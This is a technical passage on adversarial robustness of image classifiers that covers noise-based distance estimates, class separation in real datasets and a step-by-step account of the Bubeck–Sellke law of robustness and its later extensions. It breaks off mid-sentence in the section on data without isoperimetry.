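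A high pixel count does not by itself make robustness impossible. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, which multiplies every l2 distance by b. They proved that the best achievable robustness grows by the same factor. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, and the researchers attribute this to the training. With adversarial training, the robust radius doubled each time the image width doubled, consistent with the theorem.

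Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are less tightly concentrated around simple patterns. They say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

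Some researchers suggested that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out for images with independent pixels by giving attacks that run in polynomial time.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided having to know the distribution of real images by adding noise with a known distribution. They took an image and made many copies, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on every pixel value. If the decision boundary is flat and the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

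s · z,

where z again depends only on μ. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, 24 times as far.

For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those expected if the boundary between classes were flat. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect given the networks' errors on noisy images. The prediction is less accurate for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance was 0.081, but the attack found an error at 0.159.

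The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within s · z of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The five models that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. The clean image is not a typical noisy copy, so the inequality does not rule out that it is further from an error than the copies are.

Moving the boundary much farther away requires making noise errors extremely rare. With s = 0.1, moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 means reducing the error rate from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

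Reaching such low error rates is difficult. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of s = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. A better classifier for the same data may still exist, but it would have to make far fewer errors on noisy images than current ones do.

### Distances between classes in real datasets

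Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. These include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a selection of ImageNet's classes. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distances in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

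| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. Apart from these exceptions, the classes in every dataset were more than twice the usual attack radius apart, so the regions of permitted changes around images from different classes never overlap.

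Yang and colleagues then proved that a smooth and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and it picks the class with the lowest score. Moving an input by some amount changes its distance to any set by at most that amount, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A member of a class has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. If it moves by less than r, the first score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

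For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues inferred that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images, and that any conflict comes from current training methods.

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness must conflict. One feature matches the label except for an occasional random flip. The many other features follow overlapping Gaussian distributions, averaging r for one class and −r for the other. Adding up these weak features gives high accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 2r can make one class look like the other. A classifier that relies only on the first feature avoids this attack but gets the flipped cases wrong. Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way.

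### Why the proofs and the measurements can both be right

Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that makes no errors, whereas the theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues apply only to classifiers that make some. Both kinds of result hold on the spheres task. Its classes are 0.3 apart and a perfect smooth classifier exists, but if a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most 0.10. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows that a sufficiently accurate classifier can be turned into a provably robust one, though on the spheres task the guaranteed radius is smaller than the best possible.

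The assumed distribution matters just as much, because some distributions rule out a smooth and accurate classifier. Suppose both classes come in equal shares from a single distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, the condition that makes smooth functions nearly constant, with c = 1. Suppose also that the score must be at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. Whatever the average score is, at least half of the inputs have scores that differ from it by 1 or more. Isoperimetry limits this share to 2 exp(−d / (2L²)), so the Lipschitz constant L must be at least √(d/2.77), which is about 13 for d = 500 and 233 for d = 150,528.

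On the spheres task, a score that reaches ±1 needs a Lipschitz constant of only 1/0.15 = 6.7, in any number of dimensions. Each sphere satisfies isoperimetry, but their combination does not, because a smooth function can take one value on the first sphere and another on the second. Real data could allow smooth classifiers for the same reason if each class varies in many directions but stays well away from the others.

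Gilmer and colleagues made a rough estimate of concentration on real images. They looked for a half-space that contained 1% of MNIST's training images and was as far as possible from the rest, aligning it with the direction in which the digits vary most. It also contained 1% of the test images, and the average l2 distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. For the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which had an error rate of 1.4%, the estimated average distance was 5.0.

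So the geometry of MNIST allows errors to be much farther from the images than those of the ordinary network. However, the half-space is not the error set of any trained classifier, and a useful classifier might be unable to confine its errors to such a region. The estimate also covers only one dataset of simple images, and Shafahi and colleagues' comparison suggests that CIFAR-10 may be less favourable.

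The measured distances between classes come from finite samples, which is a weakness because random points in high dimensions are far apart even when the regions they come from are close together. With 10,000 points drawn from each of Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, the nearest two from different spheres would typically be about 1.4 apart, although the true gap between the spheres is 0.3. The distances in Yang and colleagues' table may also overstate how far apart the classes are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. However, none of the test images was close to a training image of another class, so close pairs must at least be rare.

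Separation also does not provide a way to label new images. The construction in the proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but in practice only the training images are available. Using those instead gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which can fail badly on separated classes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that it mislabels points in the spheres task, because a new point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from the training points on its own sphere and only 1.64 from those on the inner one. The same paper describes a robust classifier that works on this task. It links all points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2, so that points on the inner sphere form one tightly linked group while those on the outer sphere stay isolated.

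Noisy labels also undermine separation, because examples with conflicting labels eventually come close together as a training set grows. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is mislabelled or inaccurate. They prove that any function that fits noisy data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect there.

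More recent work on isoperimetry and adversarial examples has not settled which kind of distribution real images follow. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth, with no restriction on width. Like the earlier theorems on random networks, this result does not cover trained classifiers.

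### The difficulty of learning the smooth classifier

If a smooth and accurate classifier exists for real images, training still has to find it from a limited number of examples. Yang and colleagues tested three training methods designed for robustness, including adversarial training. These produced the smoothest and most robust networks in their comparison, but accuracy was much higher on training images than on test images, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout to two of the methods narrowed this gap and improved accuracy, robustness and smoothness on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty and stresses the amount of training data.

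The spheres task allows a cleaner test of the effect of the amount of data, because the right answer is known. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of squaring units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors on either sphere if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All 500 ended up in this range when the supply of training points was unlimited, but 325 fell outside it when the network was trained on one million points. The network trained on one million points still had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, because the effects of too-large and too-small coefficients cancel out for almost every random point, but an attacker can pick a point where they don't.

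They then started the network with perfect coefficients and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

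## The isoperimetry theorem on model size, step by step

A network may have too few parameters to represent a smooth function that fits the training data. The law of robustness concerns how many parameters a network needs to do so.

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m units, which compute

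f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m ψ(w_m·x + b_m).

Here ψ is a fixed Lipschitz function such as the ReLU, each w is a list of d weights, and each a and b is a single number. Their training data are n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with a coin flip deciding whether each label is +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

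√(n/m).

Earlier work had shown that about n/d units are enough to fit the labels. With so few units, the conjecture implies a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Reducing it to a fixed constant requires about one unit per training point, which is d times as many.

The number of units translates directly into a number of parameters. Each unit has d input weights, one bias and one output weight, so p = m(d + 2), or about md. Replacing m by p/d turns √(n/m) into

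√(nd/p),

which no longer refers to layers or units and could therefore apply to other kinds of model.

It is easy to build a smooth network with one unit per training point. The unit for the point xᵢ is 10 · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9), which equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 outside a small cap of the sphere around xᵢ. In high dimensions these caps almost certainly don't overlap. The sum of the units, each given the sign of its point's label, therefore fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.

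A projection argument shows why a network with few units has to be steep. The network's output depends on x only through the m numbers w₁·x to w_m·x, and so only on the projection of x onto an m-dimensional subspace. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, but their projections are typically only 1.41 × √(m/d) apart. If the points have opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 over that shorter distance, which requires a slope of order √(d/m). Bubeck and colleagues proved that, when n is at least d, a slope of this order is required even if the subspace is chosen to suit the data. This proves the conjecture when n is of order d, but the bound does not grow with n, so it is too weak for larger datasets.

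They also trained networks on random labels, kept those that memorised them, and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 new random points. This gradient grew roughly in proportion to √(n/m). In another experiment, with n = 10,000 and d between 10 and 5,000, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant for networks with n units and grew in proportion to √d for networks with 10n/d units.

These experiments support the conjecture only for trained networks, but the conjecture covers every choice of weights. Measuring gradients at random points can also miss the steepest places. The network built from caps has slopes of up to 10, but a random point almost never falls inside a cap, so this test would give a gradient of zero.

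Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved the conjectured rate for two-layer networks with bounded weights. Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random signs. In the preprint *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) claims to prove the rate, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units with no limit on the weights.

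### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke proved the bound in its second form, √(nd/p), for almost any kind of model with adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The model has p real parameters whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.
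- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, so the noise level σ² is above zero.

Then, with high probability over the random training data, every function f that the model can represent and whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

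up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

The factor ε/σ reflects how much of the noise the model has fitted. For a model that interpolates, ε equals σ², so the factor is σ, which is 1 for coin-flip labels. In the earlier example with one label in ten flipped, σ² is 0.36, so a model that fits every label has a factor of 0.6. A model that lowers its training error only to 0.18 has a factor of 0.3.

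The theorem gives no bound when the labels contain no noise, because the model might then include a smooth function that is exactly right, and a single function can be represented with very few parameters. Later papers have examined or relaxed each of the theorem's conditions.

### A single smooth function and coin-flip labels

The proof starts from one function f, fixed before anyone draws the data, and asks how likely it is to fit them by luck. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L, that the labels are coin flips, and that exactly half of them are +1. Suppose also that the average value of f is zero or less. (If it is positive, the same argument works with the points labelled −1.)

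To fit a point labelled +1, f must take a value at least 1 above its average there. By isoperimetry, a random input gives such a value with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). The inputs are independent, so the probability that f fits all n/2 of these points is at most

(2 exp(−d/(2cL²)))^(n/2).

If L is well below √d, this probability is exponentially small in nd/L². For example, with n = 10,000, d = 1,000, L = 10 and c = 1, the probability is at most 0.0135 for one point and at most about 10⁻⁹³⁵⁰ for all 5,000.

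Even without smoothness, any fixed function matches n coin flips with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ here. The exponent in this bound is of order n, whereas for a smooth function it is of order nd/L². When L is a fixed constant, the smooth function's exponent is larger by a factor of d, which gives the theorem its extra factor of d in the number of parameters.

### From one function to a finite class

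A model offers many functions, and training can pick one after seeing the data. If there are N functions to choose from, all with Lipschitz constant at most L, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times the probability for one. Leaving out constants, this is

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

If L is much smaller than √(nd/log N), the exponent is large and negative, so almost certainly none of the functions fits. In the numerical example, the class would need at least 10⁹³⁵⁰ functions before the bound allowed one of them to fit.

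Without the smoothness requirement, the same calculation gives the classical rule of about one parameter per example. With a class of N arbitrary functions, N must be about 2ⁿ for a reasonable chance that one of them matches n coin flips, so log N, which stands for the number of parameters, has to be of order n.

The coin-flip labels could be very uneven. If every label were +1, for example, a constant function would fit them. Such an imbalance is extremely unlikely, and it depends only on the labels, not on the function being tested, so the proof counts its probability once instead of multiplying it by N.

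### From a finite class to p parameters

A model with p real parameters can represent infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke approximate them with a finite set of functions, called a net, much like rounding every parameter to a fixed number of digits. Let W be the diameter of the set of allowed parameter values, and let J be the largest rate at which the output can change when the parameters change. From the parameter settings that give a Lipschitz constant of at most L, they choose a finite set such that every other such setting lies within ε/(8J) of a chosen one. Any function in the model with a Lipschitz constant of at most L then differs from some function in the net by at most ε/8 at every input.

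That is close enough for the proof. Clipping the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 never worsens the fit or the Lipschitz constant, and changing a clipped output by ε/8 raises its squared error by at most ε/2. So if some smooth function in the model has a training error of at most σ² − ε, some function in the net has an error of at most σ² − ε/2. It is therefore enough to show that no function in the net has an error that low.

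The net needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ members, which gives

log N = p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε).

So log N is proportional to p, apart from a logarithmic factor. If WJ is a million and ε is 0.5, that factor is 18.6, which lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of √18.6, or about 4.3.

The condition on parameter size keeps this logarithm small. Without it, one real number with enough digits could index an enormous list of functions, so the number of parameters would not limit how many functions the model could represent.

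### Why fitting below the noise level means following the noise

Real labels are not coin flips, and a trained model seldom fits them exactly. To cover the general case, write each label as y = g(x) + z. Here g(x) is the average label for the input x, and z is the noise, which averages zero for every x. The mean squared training error of f is then

mean (f − y)² = mean (f − g)² − 2 · mean z(f − g) + mean z².

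With many examples, the last term is close to σ². The mean of z·g is close to zero, because g does not depend on the noise that happened to occur. The first term on the right is never negative. The training error can therefore be as low as σ² − ε only if

mean z·f ≥ ε/2,

approximately. Bubeck and Sellke leave room for random fluctuations and use ε/4 in place of ε/2. To get below the noise level, the model's output has to rise and fall with the noise in the training labels.

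With one label in ten flipped, the noise z for an input whose true label is +1 is 0.2 if the recorded label is correct and −1.8 if it is wrong. A model that reproduces every recorded label has a mean z·f of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. The best predictor outputs 0.8 whichever label was recorded, so its mean z·f is close to zero.

A smooth function fixed in advance is very unlikely to follow the noise. Split its output into its average value and the deviation from that average. The average is a constant, so its product with the noise nearly cancels over the dataset. By isoperimetry, the deviations are typically no larger than about L√(c/d). Multiplying them by the noise and averaging over n examples gives a quantity whose typical size is at most of order

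σL · √(c/(nd)).

For n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and σ = L = c = 1, this is about 0.0003. If f fit coin-flip labels exactly, the mean of z·f would be 1.

Bubeck and Sellke's Theorem 2 puts the probability that the deviations contribute ε/8 or more at no more than

2 exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴cL²)).

This replaces the simpler estimate for coin flips. We still sum over the class and approximate the model by a net as before. A more careful version of the estimate uses the size of the noise and requires d to be large enough. It puts σ² in the denominator of the exponent, and solving for L then gives the factor ε/σ.

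*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) recasts this argument as a kind of bias–variance decomposition and extends it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, which most classifiers use in training.

The argument also explains why the theorem can allow mixtures, such as the two concentric spheres. A smooth function can take different values on the two spheres, but the noise averages out within each sphere if each contains enough training points. Well-separated classes can make a smooth and accurate classifier possible, as Yang and colleagues argued for real images, without making it easier for a small smooth model to memorise label noise.

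Bubeck and Sellke also state the result as a bound on generalisation. For a class of N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, the difference between training error and expected error on new data is at most of order L√(c log N/(nd)), apart from terms that do not depend on the model. No predictor has an expected error below σ², so if the class is small and smooth enough to keep this difference below ε, none of its functions can reach a training error of σ² − ε. The bound also holds for other losses that are bounded and Lipschitz. Von Berg and colleagues make a similar argument for classifiers, using the average margin in place of the Lipschitz constant.

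### Deep networks

To apply the theorem to a network with D layers, one needs to know J, the rate at which the output can change with the weights. Every later layer can enlarge the effect of changing a weight, so the available bound on J grows exponentially with depth. The theorem uses only the logarithm of J, which turns exponential growth into a factor of D:

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/(Dp)),

leaving out logarithms and treating ε and σ as constants. For networks of fixed depth, the law keeps its original form. For 50 layers, the bound is about a seventh of what it would be without the factor D. A weight that a network uses in many places, as convolutional networks do, counts as a single parameter.

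For a fixed number of parameters, the formula's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls as the depth D grows. The proof therefore rules out less for deeper networks, but this doesn't show that depth is better than width for smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke also doubt that the factor D is real. If the product of the layers' norms is at most B, they can replace D with log B, which almost removes the dependence on depth when B is only polynomially large. For the formula with D to be tight at great depth, some network would need a Lipschitz constant exponentially smaller than the product of its layers' norms, and they know of no such construction.

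The version with log B may not help much for unconstrained networks. Khromov and Singh's upper bound for ResNet-50 was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the natural logarithm of that is 62, slightly more than the network's depth.

Husain and Balle obtained a much steeper dependence on depth. They considered networks in which the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most b. Their lower bound is a constant times √(n/(2b)^(2D)), which shrinks exponentially with the number of layers D. With b = 1 and n = 10,000, seven layers are enough to bring the square root below 1. They concluded that adding layers makes robustness drastically easier to achieve. Bubeck and Sellke's formula shows that this is too optimistic when p is limited, because under their conditions a deep network's bound falls only in proportion to 1/√D.

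### Smooth functions that almost reach the bound

Bubeck and Sellke show that their lower bound is close to what models can achieve. They construct smooth functions that fit random labels with about as few parameters as the bound allows.

The construction puts a bump at each training point:

f(x) = y₁ · g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ · g(‖x − xₙ‖).

Here g is a fixed function that equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to 0 at distance ½. Random points on the sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so the bumps centered on them do not overlap, and their sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of about 2. Specifying this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each of the n training points has d coordinates and a label. This is almost exactly the number of parameters the law requires for a Lipschitz constant of fixed size, which is about nd.

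With fewer parameters, one can store the points less precisely. Choose a fixed subspace with d′ dimensions, project every input onto it, and build the bumps there. Each point now takes d′ coordinates, so the total is about p = nd′. The projection shrinks typical distances by a factor of √(d′/d), so the bumps have to be narrower by the same factor and the slope rises to order

√(d/d′) = √(nd/p).

Varying d′ therefore traces the law's whole curve, down to about log n dimensions. Below that, some projected points come too close together.

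For n = 10,000 points in d = 1,000 dimensions, storing the points in full takes about 10 million parameters. The closest two points are typically about 1.29 apart, so bumps that just touch have a slope of about 1.6. Projecting the points to 100 dimensions reduces the storage to a million parameters, but the closest two points are then about 0.28 apart and the slope is about 7. The law predicts that the slope rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The actual factor of 4.5 is larger because distances vary more in fewer dimensions.

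For two-layer ReLU networks, it is less settled how small the Lipschitz constant can be. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a constant of order √(n/m) is achievable. Their construction, which assigns a group of n/m points with the same label to each unit, gives a constant of order n/m, apart from a logarithm. With 100 points per unit, that is a factor of 100 instead of 10. They proved the conjectured rate only near the two ends of the range of network sizes, and at the small end the proof uses a different type of unit and fits the data only approximately.

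The bumps also show why the theorem is about the steepest slope and not the average one. They take up a vanishingly small share of the sphere, and the function is flat everywhere else. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A sum of bumps is also zero at almost every new input, so it is useless for prediction. The law relates size and smoothness to the fit on the training data, and a model can satisfy it by a wide margin and still make poor predictions.

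### A worked example and the size of the constants

Suppose n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, so nd is 10 million. Suppose also that the labels are coin flips, c = 1, and log N = p, which ignores the logarithm from the net. Fitting these labels already requires a slope of about 1.4, because the function has to change by 2 between points that are typically 1.41 apart. The law gives a stronger requirement only where its bound is above 1.4.

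| Parameters p | Scaling √(nd/p) | Bound from Theorem 2, ε = 0.5 | Simple bound for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.16 | 13.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The values in the scaling column depend on setting the unknown constant to 1. Under that assumption, a model with one parameter per example would have a Lipschitz constant of around 32, and a model with a thousand parameters per example could have one of about 1.

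Theorem 2 comes with an explicit constant. For it to rule out a class of N functions, log N has to be smaller than ε²nd/(10⁴cL²), so the bound it gives on the Lipschitz constant is

(ε/100) · √(nd/(c · log N)).

With ε = 0.5, this is 15.8/√p. It exceeds 1.4 only when p is below about 125, and nobody would expect a model with 125 parameters to fit half the variance of 10,000 random labels. When p = n, n cancels out, and the bound exceeds 1.4 only if d is above 80,000. Including the factor of 18.6 from the net's logarithm raises that threshold to about 1.5 million.

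Other versions with explicit constants have the same difficulty. Husain and Balle's constant is about 0.007. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a self-contained proof of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem with ε/512 in place of ε/100. This version also requires nε² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that means about 95,000 training examples, so it does not cover the worked example. Both papers state that their constants are unoptimised.

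The last column of the table suggests that much of the loss comes from the proofs. It uses the elementary argument for coin-flip labels and exact fits, in which a function has to be 1 above or below its average at half the points. Adding the probabilities over N functions gives

L ≥ √(nd / (4c · (log N + 0.35n))).

If log N = p, this stays above 1.4 up to about 1.2 million parameters. So in the simplest case, the same law can give a meaningful bound at this size. The general theorem also has to handle approximate fits and labels with any kind of noise, which makes its constant much smaller. Setting ε to 1 in Theorem 2, to match an exact fit, only raises the threshold from 125 parameters to 500.

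Real datasets also involve unknowns that a better constant would not remove. Their labels are mostly not random, and nobody knows c, the right value of d or the noise level precisely. Under the theorem, quadrupling the parameters halves the bound and quadrupling the data doubles it, but the theorem does not give the number of parameters at which a particular model could become smooth. Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimates for MNIST and ImageNet use only this scaling, with the constant set to 1.

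## What the theorem assumes and what later proofs changed

Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound of order √(nd/p) requires noisy labels, weights of limited size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. It also measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant and fit by the squared error on the training data. Later papers relax or replace each of these choices, though some prove only a much weaker bound.

### Label noise and early stopping

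The bound would be false without label noise. In the concentric spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, the function (‖x‖ − 1.15)/0.15 outputs −1 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one. It fits any number of training points exactly with two parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 6.7, whereas √(nd/p) would be about 112,000 for 50 million points in 500 dimensions.

Noise rules out such shortcuts because no simple rule can predict random errors. The bound weakens as noise decreases. Wu and colleagues cite a label error rate of 3.3%. At that rate, the factor σ for a model that interpolates is about 0.36, compared with 1 for coin-flip labels.

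The condition fits a dataset like MNIST poorly, because a person can read almost every label off the image. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest treating the difficult part of a task as noise. σ² would then be roughly the error rate of a good ordinary model on new images, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. Their theorem does not cover this interpretation, because a label can be hard to predict and still have no variance once the input is fixed.

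Von Berg and colleagues prove a law for classifiers that comes closer to it. Their law replaces σ² with the lowest error on new data that any classifier in the model achieves. This error can be above zero even with perfect labels, if the model is too limited to represent the true rule. But enlarging the model can lower the error, so the condition may hold for a small model and fail for a larger one.

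The bound also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise, because the theorem covers only functions whose training error is below σ². If one label in ten is flipped, σ² is 0.36. If the true rule is simple, a small smooth model can represent the best predictor, and stopping training once the error reaches 0.36 produces a model that the theorem does not cover. The law therefore requires a large model to memorise noisy data smoothly, but not to predict smoothly and accurately.

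Bubeck and Sellke point out this way around the theorem and say that the adversarial training experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) had already confirmed it. According to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), continued training can lower the loss on attacked training images while making the network less robust on new ones. When that happens, stopping earlier gives a more robust network.

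This fits the theorem but tests it only indirectly. Robustness on new images is a different quantity from the Lipschitz constant, and nobody knows the noise level of real image data well enough to say whether training should stop when the training error reaches that level. Nakkiran's black and white images are a cleaner case because he chose the share of wrong labels. His network was robust after one pass through the data but no longer robust by the time it fitted the wrong labels.

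### Weights of unlimited size

The theorem limits the size of the parameters because a single unlimited number could index an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke show that this can happen even in a three-layer neural network, which they build as follows:

1. Divide the unit sphere in d dimensions into 2ᵈ cells according to the signs of the coordinates, leaving out thin strips where some coordinate is nearly zero. If there are at most 2ᵈ/100 random training points, then very probably at least three quarters of them lie outside the strips and have a cell to themselves.
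2. List every way of assigning +1 or −1 to the cells. For each one, choose a function that takes the assigned values on the cells and changes gradually across the strips. The strips have a width of order 1/d^1.5, so the Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5.
3. Turn each function into a two-layer network. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem makes this possible, because it builds any continuous function of several variables from sums and functions of one variable.
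4. Add a third layer that selects one of these networks. The only adjustable parameter is the number of the chosen network in the list.

For d = 50 and one parameter (p = 1), this model matches at least three quarters of the random labels on 11 trillion examples. Its Lipschitz constant is at most about 35,000, while √(nd/p) is about 24 million.

The parameter can be as large as 2 to the power 2ᵈ, so writing it down takes about 2ᵈ binary digits. These digits encode the labels, and there are at least 100 of them for each training example. The general theorem still holds because its bound contains the logarithm of the parameter range. Here that logarithm is of the same order as 2ᵈ, which makes the bound very weak.

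The construction needs a complicated activation function that Bubeck and Sellke cannot describe explicitly, and they leave open whether a similar construction exists for ReLU networks. Real computers limit the precision of weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, p weights have at most 2^(32p) possible settings, so log N is at most about 22p, however large the weights are. The argument for finite classes then applies directly, with a bound weaker by a factor of √22, or about 4.7. So the condition on weights matters more for the mathematics than for networks in use.

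### A claimed proof for two-layer networks

Shmalo's preprint of July 2026 claims that the law needs no limit on the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU. The inputs come from a uniform distribution on a sphere in at least three dimensions or from a Gaussian. With enough data, every network of m ReLU units whose training error is ε below the noise level then satisfies, with high probability,

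Lip(f) ≥ c · ε · √(n / ((m + 1) · log(C(m + 1)nd/ε))),

where c and C are fixed constants.

Bubeck and Sellke's proof covers the set of possible weights with a finite net, which is impossible when the weights are unbounded. But large weights can still produce a simple function. For example, 1,000 · ReLU(x) − 999 · ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x). Shmalo therefore covers the set of functions rather than the set of weights.

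The proof first rewrites each network in a standard form. It scales every unit's input weights to length 1 and merges units that switch on at the same hyperplane. The result is a linear function plus a constant plus a sum of units α · ReLU(u·x − t), each with its own hyperplane. The function has a kink, or sudden change in slope, at each hyperplane.

A rigidity lemma then limits the size of each coefficient α. Pick a point that lies on one unit's hyperplane and on no other. Close to this point, all other units are linear, so the change in slope across the hyperplane comes from this unit alone and equals α. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope in any direction lies between −L and L, so it can change by at most 2L. Hence

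|α| ≤ 2L,

however large the original weights were. On the sphere, the limit is 2L/√(1 − t²), because the hyperplane generally meets the surface at an angle. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 on a ball, for instance, has no coefficient above 10 in standard form. Smooth networks therefore correspond to a bounded set of standard parameters. A finite net can cover this set, and the rest of the argument resembles Bubeck and Sellke's.

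The lemma fails on a circle, where each kink occupies only two points and other units with kinks at the same points can cancel it. It also has no counterpart for smooth activations, because two smooth units with nearly equal inputs and coefficients of 1/η and −1/η can produce a well-behaved function even as η approaches zero. For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo claims the conjectured rate only in certain cases, mainly very narrow networks.

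Shmalo concludes that depth two is the critical depth, since three-layer networks need the limit on weights and two-layer networks whose activations have kinks do not. But the two cases differ in activation as well as depth. The three-layer counterexample uses an artificial activation, so it does not show that a three-layer ReLU network can violate the law.

The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed, so its result should count as a claim, not yet as an established theorem. Even if the result is correct, the version of the conjecture without the logarithm remains open.

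### Data without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is hard to verify for real images, which do not fill the space of all possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the data need not fill that space. Isoperimetry also holds on suitably curved lower-dimensional surfaces, with the dimension of the surface in place of the number of pixels. Their theorem also covers mixtures, so the data can form several separate clusters.

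The number of clusters, k, has to be small compared with the number of examples. A single point satisfies isoperimetry trivially, because every function is constant on it, so any finite list of points counts as a mixture. To exclude long lists, the theorem requires

10⁴ · k · log(8k/δ) ≤ nε²,

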